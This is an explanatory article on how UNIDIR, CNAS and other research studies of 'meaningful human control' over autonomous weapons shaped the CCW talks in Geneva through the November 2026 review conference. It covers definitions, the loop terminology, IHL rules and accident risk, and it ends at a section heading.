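# Expert and think-tank studies on human control over weapons and their influence on the Geneva talks

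## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the terms they use

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva, under a treaty on conventional weapons, to discuss whether such weapons need their own rules and how much control people must keep over them. UN papers call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Research institutes, think tanks and the Red Cross have followed the talks from the start, and their studies described for delegations what "human control" could mean in practice.

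A few weapons of this kind have existed for decades. Israel Aerospace Industries has sold one, the Harpy, since the 1990s. A crew launches it from a truck towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there until its sensor picks up a signal that matches a radar type on its stored list, then dives into the source and explodes. The crew chooses the area, the type of target and the moment of launch, but not the particular radar, and may not know what is next to it when the Harpy strikes.

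Engineers, officers and campaigners often sort weapons by the operator's place in a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and firing. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon fires only after someone has approved the target, as when a drone crew fires a missile at a vehicle on their screen. With a person *on the loop*, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun, which many warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. With people *out of the loop*, nobody intervenes after activation, as with the Harpy. Human Rights Watch made the three terms widely known in its November 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. The terms are useful but crude, because an operator counts as "on the loop" whether they have two seconds or ten minutes to veto a shot, and because the terms leave out everything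 the crew decided before launch.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to all these weapons. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct force only at military targets, not at civilians or civilian objects. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires them to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off the attack if circumstances change. Each rule requires a judgment about a particular place at a particular time. A Harpy crew has to make that judgment before launch, using information that may be out of date by the time the weapon hits. The legal question underlying most of the debate about control is how out of date that information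 may be, and what limits on area, duration and type of target would keep the judgment sound.

### Two phrases from before the talks

Two rival phrases for the human role were in use before the first Geneva meeting. The earlier one comes from the US Department of Defense, which issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also defines an autonomous weapon, using the verbs "select" and "engage", and most later writers borrowed or adapted that definition. The directive does not ban such weapons, but senior officials must approve certain kinds before development and again before the armed forces field them.

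The other phrase is "meaningful human control". Article 36, a small British campaign group named after a treaty article on the legal review of new weapons, introduced it in 2013 in a critique of British government policy. The group wanted states to require such control over individual attacks. Later that year it outlined what this would involve: the people responsible must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a person must act to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

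"Control" suggests a continuing hold on the weapon and its effects, whereas a commander can exercise "judgment" once, in deciding to send the weapon out. "Meaningful" implies a minimum that a given weapon might fail to meet, while "appropriate" lets the level vary. US officials have defended "appropriate" by arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. Neither phrase came with a test, so a diplomat who supported meaningful human control in 2014 could not have said precisely whether a Harpy crew had it.

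### The convention and its rule of consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes it as a 1980 framework convention for restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are in five protocols, each covering one category of weapon. A new protocol binds only the states that join it. The best-known precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had used such lasers in war. That protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, compared with 128 for the convention.

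Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. In practice, though, the parties decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state objects. This lets a single government block a text over one word, and governments do use this power. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, a campaign group's account of one round, attributes a thin outcome document to Russian and US objections, including objections to references to human control. States can also use procedure to obstruct the talks. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that the parties had to hold their November 2024 annual meeting informally because Russia would accept the rules of procedure only with limits on observers.

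Delegates who want an agreement under these conditions look for terms that governments with opposed aims can all accept, and such terms tend to be loose. One example is "human–machine interaction", which covers the ways people direct, supervise and interrupt a weapon. Delegates in Geneva have used it as a neutral substitute for "control", because a state can discuss interaction without conceding that the law requires control. A study that supplies a usable term or distinction can matter a good deal in these talks, provided no delegation objects to the term.

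Unlike the Geneva talks, the UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee approved a draft resolution urging the CCW parties to move to negotiations on these weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Any of the five that is a CCW party could block a move to negotiations in Geneva on its own.

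### From informal meetings to a mandate to draft

In 2013 the CCW parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, each with a report to the parties. Outside specialists gave presentations at these meetings, but states did not negotiate. In 2016 the Fifth Review Conference, one of the larger meetings that the parties hold about every five years, set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the GGE consists of state delegations, made up mostly of diplomats with some lawyers and military officers.

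In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, which start from the premise that IHL applies to these weapons in full. Its 2023 report went somewhat further and recorded common ground on weapons that nobody could use lawfully. That November the parties gave the group the new task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allows for a treaty, a political declaration or a manual. In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch representative called it "a carefully crafted formula".

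The Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 and worked through a "rolling text", a draft of elements that the chair revised after each round. Square brackets marked wording that delegations had not yet agreed on. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 parties to the convention, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group adopted its final report, with the elements, by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting.

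The Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, was to decide what to do with the elements. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, gives the most detailed account of the conference's final document. The United States wanted a non-binding document, arguing that states could put it into effect at once and amend it as technology changed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. A third proposal, in the conference's own papers, gave negotiators until 2028.

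| Proposal or decision | What the expert group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Final decision | Instrument of open legal nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

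The choice of verb mattered on the last night. Løvold (2026) follows the changing drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He is critical of the outcome and writes for a newsletter published by Lex International. By Friday afternoon the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol". This was weakened to a "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was removed. At about two in the morning the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Japanese account of the final document supports his main point that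 the word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision.

The conference closed after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, a day late. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported for Reuters that about 100 countries had backed legally binding rules on a short timetable, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Under the decision, the expert group will specify how IHL applies to these weapons, consider whether the law needs further development, and recommend in its 2028 report what legal form the instrument should take. The instrument could still be either a binding protocol or a non-binding document, and the group must also agree on its recommendation by consensus.

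*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" as a significant step forward. The mandate does go somewhat further than the 2023 one, which covered only elements of an instrument, because the group now has to write the instrument itself. Campaigners answered that two more years without a commitment to binding rules give the technology time to advance faster than the negotiations. Some observers now want a separate process outside the CCW, where no single state could veto an agreement.

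### Why delegations turned to outside studies

Delegates to these talks need some grasp of sensors and software, of how a headquarters plans a strike, and of the law of targeting. Few foreign ministries employ people who know all three. In the smaller missions in Geneva, one or two diplomats may cover all of disarmament as well as other UN business, and their countries have no air force that has tested such weapons and could advise them. The armed forces and arms manufacturers of a few states hold most of this knowledge, and some of those states oppose binding rules and have little interest in sharing it. The parties acknowledged the need in the 2023 mandate by instructing the expert group to bring in legal, military and technological expertise. The convention's secretariat is too small to fill the gap, and the 2026 conference added only one full-time post.

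Four organisations provided much of the help. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous research institute within the UN, with offices in the Geneva complex where the delegations meet. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington defence policy think tank with close ties to the US government and armed forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is a Swedish institute best known for its figures on military spending and the arms trade.

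The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation to which states have given a legal mandate, through the Geneva Conventions and the statutes of the Red Cross movement, to protect people in war and to work for the application and development of IHL. Its studies give delegations high-quality legal analysis, but it is also asking those delegations for a treaty. Since 2021 it has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, and to restrict all others. After the November 2026 conference, ICRC (2026) publicly regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

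## UNIDIR's early papers on what human control should cover

UNIDIR began studying autonomous weapons in 2013, with project money from the Dutch and Swiss governments. In March 2014 it held a three-day meeting of specialists in law, ethics, artificial intelligence, defence and military strategy. Participants included Christof Heyns, a UN human rights rapporteur who had called for a moratorium on such weapons in 2013, and Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. The resulting paper, *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), came out in May, the month of the first CCW meeting on these weapons. UNIDIR recommended no policy and took no side on a ban, but the campaigners' thinking was part of its work from the start.

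### The case against starting from technology

UNIDIR treated autonomy as a property of particular functions and wanted delegates to name the functions that worried them. Many people at the time pictured autonomy as a scale from remote control to full autonomy, which UNIDIR thought became less useful the further one moved from remote control. Governments and manufacturers disagreed about where a given weapon belonged on it. "Fire-and-forget" missiles, which need no guidance after launch, were in wide use as ordinary weapons, yet the Royal Air Force had described one of its own, the Brimstone, as "fully autonomous". The scale also didn't show which functions a weapon performed by itself, even though far more people object to a weapon choosing what to attack than to one navigating on its own.

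It also listed seven variables that increase or limit a system's autonomy, taken from an unpublished note by the computer scientist Kristian Hammond. The variables are how the system pursues goals, how predictable it is, how people communicate with it, how deeply it reasons, how well its sensors tell things apart, where it may operate and what actions it can take. The Phalanx gun shows how they combine, as it fires with little or no human control in real time, but at incoming missiles, in defence of a ship and usually in open surroundings. People would react very differently to a weapon with as much freedom in a city full of civilians.

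Such defensive systems had been used for three decades with little debate, which UNIDIR took as a sign that people accepted them. This is evidence of what people thought more than of whether the systems were safe. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft.

UNIDIR gave several reasons for not building the talks around technology. The historian David Edgerton had observed that the promoters of new technologies set the agenda for discussing them, and UNIDIR feared that delegates would have to either accept a new weapon whole or forgo it. Armed forces also change how they use their equipment. They might first field an autonomous weapon in empty areas and then move it into crowded ones without a new legal review, and troops in battle tend to find ways around safety features. Finally, machines were likely to change faster than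 diplomats could learn about them, and a technical definition adopted too early would be easy to evade. UNIDIR preferred to ask whether people would want a weapon to do a certain thing if it could.

Delegates could postpone the technical questions in this way, but not avoid them. Most of the seven variables are technical, and a limit on where a weapon may operate is only as reliable as the weapon's navigation.

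The May paper contained only a few questions about meaningful human control, but one of them has remained central to the debate. People can program limits into a weapon before launch, such as an area, a time limit and an instruction for ambiguous situations. UNIDIR asked whether such limits are an adequate form of human control or merely a replacement for control in real time. It also suggested tying "meaningful human control" to "attacks", because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already defines that word as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence".

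### Control over what?

UNIDIR convened another group of experts, again including Moyes, in May 2014 and then devoted a paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), to the phrase "meaningful human control". It was out by 25 November, when CNAS's *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* (2014) recommended it as an important contribution. One heading in the UNIDIR paper reads "Meaningful Human Control over", followed by a blank. Article 36's phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks", but many delegates and campaigners had dropped the last three words. UNIDIR pointed out that people using the short form might mean control over the weapon system, over its critical functions (the ICRC's term for acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) or over each attack, and urged them to say which.

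Whether the Harpy, the radar-hunting weapon, counts as under human control depends on what people must control. If they must control the weapon *system*, a government can argue that the Harpy qualifies, because its engineers tested it and its crew know what it will do and set its limits before launch. If they must control the *critical functions*, the Harpy does not qualify, because nobody takes part in them after launch.

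Under Article 36's wording, the result depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a crew launches several Harpys at an air-defence network. If the launch is the attack, a person started it, and the remaining question is whether the crew knew enough about the area. If each dive is a separate attack, nobody decided on each one. The legal definition of "attack" that UNIDIR had recommended does not settle how many attacks a salvo contains. Campaigners generally kept the narrow wording. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), for example, is about weapons without "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

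UNIDIR also called "meaningful" an inherently subjective word and noted that people disagree about what "control" means. Some think it means that an operator watches the system and makes every critical decision, above all the decision to attack a given target. This reading rules out autonomous weapons altogether. Others think people can exercise enough control through good design if the weapon then behaves reliably, a reading that permits many autonomous weapons.

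UNIDIR still preferred the phrase to talk of a person "in" or "on" the loop. The phrase draws attention to the quality of the control and implies that people are responsible for the decisions. It also lets governments without engineers take part in the discussion and leaves room for ethics as well as law. UNIDIR added some hard cases that a rule would have to deal with. It asked how people would keep control of a weapon when the enemy jams its radio link, and what would happen between two advanced armies if machines on both sides decided faster than anyone could follow. It also asked whether the requirement applies to every step before an attack, including gathering intelligence and estimating civilian harm, or only to the last one.

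### Eight parameters and their doubts

To clarify what human control means, UNIDIR examined eight parameters that shape people's control over a weapon and raised doubts about nearly all of them.

UNIDIR began with the *function of the weapon*. To control a weapon, operators and commanders need to understand what it does and what is in the target area, so that they can judge whether it suits the attack. But an autonomous weapon makes part of that assessment itself after they activate it. UNIDIR saw a problem of responsibility if the effects then differ from what the commander intended. It proposed studying Phalanx and the Israeli rocket-defence system Iron Dome to find out why their use had caused so little concern.

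*Limits on space* would confine a weapon to surroundings in which it behaves as expected. UNIDIR doubted that such limits would last, since armed forces have always used weapons for purposes they were not designed for. The sea was the obvious place to begin because it is relatively empty, and UNIDIR published a separate paper on the maritime environment in 2015.

*Limits on time* had precedents in the law on mines. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. The CCW's Amended Protocol II (1996) sets limits for anti-personnel mines that armed forces scatter from aircraft or fire from guns. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand activated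 mines still works after 120 days.

An autonomous weapon could have a similar time limit. Once its expected mission time had passed, people would have to resume direct control of it or deploy it again. UNIDIR asked whether users would simply reactivate it automatically each time, and how anyone could verify that a submarine drone out of radio contact had stopped. The comparison with mines is also weak because a flying weapon, unlike a drifting mine, can search a large area in an hour, so a time limit means little without a limit on area. However, the mine rules do show that states have been willing to write specific time limits into treaties.

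*Predictability* depends largely on the weapon's function and on where and how long it operates. A system that behaves predictably at sea may not do so in a city, and behaviour that its programmer expected may surprise a commander. UNIDIR also distinguished predictable actions from predictable results. A Harpy dives at a matching radar signal every time, but the harm it does depends on who is nearby.

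States might allow more autonomy in weapons that attack objects than in weapons that attack people. UNIDIR objected that armed forces may not respect this distinction in practice, and that weapons aimed at objects can severely affect civilians in towns. It was similarly cautious about allowing more autonomy in stationary weapons than in mobile ones that search for targets. A fixed gun must still distinguish soldiers from civilians, and someone or something must still judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

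The *standard of compliance* is a different kind of problem, because armies expect soldiers to obey the law every time and can punish those who do not, while no machine works perfectly. UNIDIR asked whether it would be lawful to deploy a weapon knowing it would sometimes break the rules, and what could replace punishment for an object. The protocol on mines tolerates a failure rate, but only for mines that fail to switch off. States would find it much harder to agree on an acceptable rate of attacks on the wrong people.

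UNIDIR's last parameter was *verification*, meaning ways to check that states follow any rule they adopt. It doubted whether governments would apply their existing reporting arrangements to autonomous weapons, or publish their policies as the United States had done.

The eight parameters differ in kind. A commander can put limits on area, time and target type into an order, and an engineer can build them into a weapon. Predictability is partly a result of those limits. Compliance concerns the standard a state must meet, and verification concerns how others would know that it had met it. UNIDIR set no thresholds, so the list gave delegates topics to discuss but no test for judging a weapon. Cook later tried to supply one in *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, which recommended judging a weapon by time, geography and "discernment". Time and geography directly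 match two of UNIDIR's parameters.

### Predictability and intent as rival frames

Speakers at the CCW meeting in May 2014 had suggested other ways to organise the debate, and UNIDIR compared two of them with meaningful human control.

One approach was to consider only how predictably a weapon would comply with IHL. Its supporters reason that states already weighed ethics against military need when they negotiated IHL, so they need not reopen those questions for a new type of weapon. In their view, a weapon is acceptable if it can follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. This approach relies on rules that states already accept. In principle, engineers can also measure a weapon's performance before deployment and compare it with that of soldiers.

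UNIDIR doubted that the measurements would mean much. Tests cannot reproduce every battlefield, and cheaper copies or modified versions of a weapon would probably comply less well than the tested model. Programmers would also have to turn legal judgments into machine-readable data. UNIDIR gave the example of an algorithm that classes all males between 15 and 45 as combatants, which would build a contested practice of drone warfare into software. More broadly, it objected that this approach treats every ethical question as settled by existing law. In a 2015 paper on ethics and social values, UNIDIR argued that these lie close to the core of the discussion.

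The other suggestion was to require human *intent* behind every decision to attack with potentially lethal results. This addresses a central worry for many people, that a machine might kill someone whose death no person intended. But it is unclear whose intent would count. UNIDIR named the designer, the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander and the operator as possibilities. If programming a weapon is enough to express an intention, almost any weapon would meet the requirement. Intent is also only one of the ethical concerns people have about these weapons.

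UNIDIR concluded that meaningful human control covers both ideas and that their supporters already had common ground. This is partly right, since nobody can control a weapon without some intention and some idea of what it will do. But the two approaches disagree about the most important case, a weapon that attacks the wrong target less often than trained soldiers do in honest tests. Someone who cares only about predictable compliance would accept it without supervision and might even prefer it, while someone who insists on human control over each attack would still reject it. Governments that agreed to discuss "control" in 2014 had not settled this disagreement.

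### An approach, "not a solution"

UNIDIR presented the phrase as a way to approach the discussion, "not a solution" to the technical, legal and moral questions. It also thought that states might not need to define the phrase precisely, since treaties use other law-of-war terms, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects", without defining them. The British and American governments already had policies requiring human control or human judgment, which UNIDIR took as a sign that some of the ideas behind the phrase were already accepted.

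There is a good practical argument for leaving the phrase open, since doing so kept governments in the talks that would have walked away from a precise definition. The CCW works by consensus, and any precise definition in 2014 would have condemned some government's weapons. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre, then a fellow at CNAS, noted that large numbers of existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the May meeting.

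The objection is that an undefined phrase only moves the dispute to the word "meaningful". UNIDIR's comparison with older terms helps its case less than it seems to, because states did not rely on those terms alone. Amended Protocol II, which UNIDIR cited for its time limits, defines "indiscriminate use" of a mine as placing it where there is no military target, delivering it by a means that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or placing it where the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The protocol also sets numerical technical requirements. The general principle gave negotiators a reason to write these rules but did not replace them.

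Later events supported the objection. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017) reports that by October 2017, 19 states wanted a pre-emptive ban and many more had endorsed meaningful human control, still without a shared definition. The Netherlands, which endorsed the phrase, held that people exercise meaningful control in a "wider loop", when they choose targets and weapons, plan the attack and estimate the civilian harm. On this view, a weapon that nobody can stop after launch may still be under meaningful human control if people did the earlier work properly. A campaigner who wants control over every individual attack could use the same phrase to mean nearly the opposite. The phrase affected the discussion as UNIDIR had said it would, but a treaty that relied on the phrase alone would have left each government to judge its own weapons.

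### Accidents and the limits of supervision

The 2014 papers mostly dealt with weapons that work as their users intend, and UNIDIR then turned to the risk of unintended behaviour. Borrie (2016) asked in *Unintentional risks*, a presentation given in Geneva on 11 April, whether meaningful human control has a safety dimension. After an expert meeting that month, UNIDIR published *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016).

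The argument rests on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Some systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways operators cannot see, and tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads at once to others. Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, even with careful design. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators disbelieved correct readings because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave. UNIDIR expected many autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled too, especially those using machine learning, whose inner workings engineers could not fully inspect. It also noted the risk of fast, unplanned interactions between opposing systems, like the "flash crashes" that trading algorithms have caused on financial markets.

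UNIDIR argued that a common proposal in the CCW, to have people and machines work as a team with the person ready to step in, would not be enough by itself. Research on aircraft autopilots and other automated systems had found that operators lose track of what the machine is doing, trust it too much, and then have to take over at the worst moment. Adding a person as a back-up can also make a system harder to understand, because it adds another set of interactions. UNIDIR used the term "designated scapegoats" for people who must answer for a machine they cannot understand or control in time.

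Military aims can also conflict with safety. A commander who wants surprise may order radio silence, which prevents an operator from watching the weapon and shutting it down. Commanders also don't want a weapon to be so predictable that the enemy can easily counter it. This is a problem for the 2014 list, which included predictability as one of the conditions of control.

UNIDIR had no record of accidents with fully autonomous weapons to draw on, so it argued by analogy from power stations, spacecraft and aviation. It acknowledged the rival "high reliability" theorists, who point to organisations such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres that handle dangerous technology with few accidents. Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so a government cannot use it to judge whether an autonomous weapon would kill more people by mistake than soldiers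 with ordinary weapons would. The evidence on supervision is stronger, because it comes from studies of real operators. It counts against any rule that requires only a person at a screen with a stop button.

UNIDIR described a ban or moratorium that would require whoever wanted to introduce the weapons to prove they were safe, but thought it had little chance. It also considered common technical standards for testing, but warned that reliable fail-safes might prove a "pipe dream". At the least, it wanted delegates to discuss accidents when they discussed control. UNIDIR examined some of the technical causes of accidents in papers on cyber operations in 2017 and on artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias in 2018.

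### Three ways to define autonomy

Under its first mandate, the expert group was to consider a working definition of these weapons. UNIDIR wrote its 2017 primer for that task and sorted the existing proposals into three approaches.

A definition based on *technology* describes a physical object, as the CCW had usually done for other weapons. But engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and a description of the latest equipment soon goes out of date. A defensive system may also be physically identical to an offensive one. UNIDIR imagined a driverless supply convoy with a gun to protect itself, which would have the sensors and firepower of a weapon even though nobody had designed it as one.

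A definition based on the human's role starts from what people do and what they have handed over to machines. It fits existing law and requires little technical knowledge. UNIDIR made the same two arguments for meaningful human control in 2014. The weakness of this definition is practical, because automation changes how people behave and engineers find it hard to test a system that includes a person.

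A definition by *task* lists what the weapon does without human help. The main example is the ICRC's, which is based on selecting and attacking targets. It is simple and does not depend on any particular technology, but some governments dislike that it covers weapons armed forces already use. "Select" is also hard to define. If people load a list of target types and the machine looks for a match, UNIDIR asked, which of them has selected the target?

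UNIDIR examined six definitions in detail. The Harpy gives an idea of how much they differed, although UNIDIR did not apply all six to a single weapon.

| Definition proposed by | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does the Harpy count? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | It selects and engages targets that fit set criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch | Yes, if the crew cannot call it back |
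| France | It has no link at all to the chain of command, and probably learns by itself | No |
| ICRC | It selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
| Switzerland | It wholly or partly replaces a person in tasks governed by IHL | Yes, with most other modern weapons |
| United Kingdom | It understands what its commander intends | No |
| United States | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further intervention | Yes, unless "radars in this area" is a target group chosen by the operator |

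The British and French wordings are so strict that hardly any existing weapon would meet them, and UNIDIR could not see how anyone would test whether a machine understands a commander's intent. The Swiss wording is too loose. UNIDIR worried that the exception in the American wording would let a commander name a whole class of objects, such as "vehicles", as the target. The weapon would then count as only semi-autonomous even though it behaved like an autonomous one.

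UNIDIR argued that governments could use all three approaches if they took them in the right order. It said they should agree first on the role they wanted people to keep, then on the tasks that might threaten that role, and only then on the technical features to require or avoid. They should also define autonomous weapons broadly before deciding which ones needed rules, so that calling a weapon autonomous would not imply that it was unlawful. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) thought it might be possible to combine the approaches, but added that some gradations of autonomy may be impossible to put into words.

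The proposed order is sensible, but it begins with the point on which governments disagreed most. UNIDIR itself expected them to push for definitions that served their own interests. A government that feared new rules had good reason to insist on a narrow definition before it would discuss the human role.

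## The 2015 CNAS primer and its three components of control

UNIDIR deliberately left the meaning of "meaningful human control" open. Horowitz and Scharre, researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS, tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (March 2015). They warned that an undefined phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that seemed to solve the problem while leading governments into bad policy.

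Michael Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Paul Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 US directive. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2014), he had also given one of the opening technical presentations at the first CCW meeting, on trends in existing weapons. Their paper was the second in a CNAS series funded by the MacArthur Foundation. The first, from February 2015, dealt with what makes a weapon autonomous or semi-autonomous.

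The 2015 CNAS primer first reviews what advocates of meaningful human control had written, to find out what the phrase was supposed to achieve. It then examines how people control weapons that armed forces already use, and looks for what the cases have in common. The cases are short sketches of typical engagements, and the paper has no data on how well operators perform in them.

### Three concerns and a light bulb

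Horowitz and Scharre found three concerns in the advocates' statements, one of which was *accountability*. A weapon that complies with every rule when it works properly could malfunction and hit the wrong target. People designed, tested and launched it, but none of them chose that target, so perhaps nobody would be held responsible for the deaths.

Another was *moral responsibility*. Machines are not moral agents, and weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgment as well as a legal one. Some advocates therefore want people to make that judgment even if a machine could make it lawfully.

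The last component was *controllability*. Armed forces rarely want weapons they cannot control, but some will accept more risk than others, especially if they fear falling behind a rival. A failure could also be worse than with older weapons, because an autonomous weapon might go on attacking the wrong targets. Scharre later asked, in a February 2016 CNAS report on operational risk, how much damage such a weapon could do before someone stopped it.

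The two authors borrowed an example from the philosopher Peter Asaro to show what "meaningful" should exclude. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the target or the consequences. At the opposite extreme, someone kills an enemy with a sword or bare hands.

A pilot who fires at a blip on a screen may seem similar to the person in the room. Horowitz and Scharre thought the pilot differs by exercising judgment, combining the sensor reading with knowledge of the weapon, the likely targets and the wider situation. The example shows that it is not enough to require a human to pull the trigger. It is less helpful for assessing an operator who has ten seconds to accept a computer's recommendation, and who knows more than the person in the room but perhaps not enough to exercise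 such judgment.

### Fitting the definition to existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre insisted that a definition should not rule out weapons that armed forces use without controversy, including some that make civilian casualties less likely. Governments would not adopt a definition that did. Campaigners said they were worried about future weapons, but a definition that condemned large parts of today's arsenals could not show how future weapons would differ.

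The primer describes how people exercise control in several settings. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has ordered the raid, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. All three decisions matter, and it is not obvious which is the point of control.

In an air strike on a fixed target, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may have chosen the target long before the pilot takes off. If a threat appears during the flight, the pilot may have to decide alone and quickly. When aircraft support troops, a controller on the ground may be mainly responsible. Ships' crews rely on computers to find and identify targets beyond the horizon, as do pilots in long-range air combat.

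The most automated cases were supervised defensive systems like Phalanx, which at least 30 countries had. People set the rules for using these systems and decide when to switch them on, but do not approve each shot, because an attack may leave no time for that.

The primer concluded that control was meaningful in all these cases, though people exercised it differently. Each person was responsible for their own decision, whether choosing the target or releasing the weapon, so no single person needed complete information.

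### Three components and two rival definitions

Horowitz and Scharre derived three components of meaningful human control from these cases. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The third is that the weapon is designed and tested so that people can control it, and that its operators are properly trained.

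Two definitions already existed. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set out requirements for information, action and accountability. At the May 2014 CCW meeting, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics who want limits on military robots, proposed stricter "minimum necessary standards".

| | Article 36, 2013 | ICRAC, 2014 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 |
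|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Adequate knowledge of the target area, the reason for suggesting the target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects | Full awareness of the target area | Enough to judge whether the action is lawful |
| Human part in the attack | A positive action to start it | Active mental participation, with sufficient time to deliberate | An informed, conscious decision |
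| Changes after planning or launch | No separate requirement | Ability to notice and react to them, and a means of stopping the attack rapidly | No general requirement |
| Accountability | A separate requirement | Not in the list | Expected to follow from the other components |
| Testing and training | Not in the list | Not in the list | A separate requirement |
| What people must control | Each individual attack | The attack | Left open |

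The CNAS definition is closer to Article 36's than to ICRAC's. Horowitz and Scharre preferred Article 36's word "adequate" to ICRAC's "full", but they measured adequacy by whether the person can judge the lawfulness of the action. Article 36 also wanted operators to know why a particular object was identified as a target and what the weapon's longer-term effects would be. Horowitz and Scharre drew on UNIDIR's parameters and the technical requirements in the US directive to add a point on testing and training that neither of the other lists included.

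Horowitz and Scharre were much less definite about what people must control. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need fresh consideration of the target and its surroundings. Horowitz and Scharre quoted this passage but left the question open. They noted that people might exercise control by setting rules of engagement, ordering a particular attack or designing the weapon properly. A delegate who accepted the three components could therefore still hold that rules written at headquarters were enough, a standard very few weapons would fail.

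### Full awareness and the power to abort

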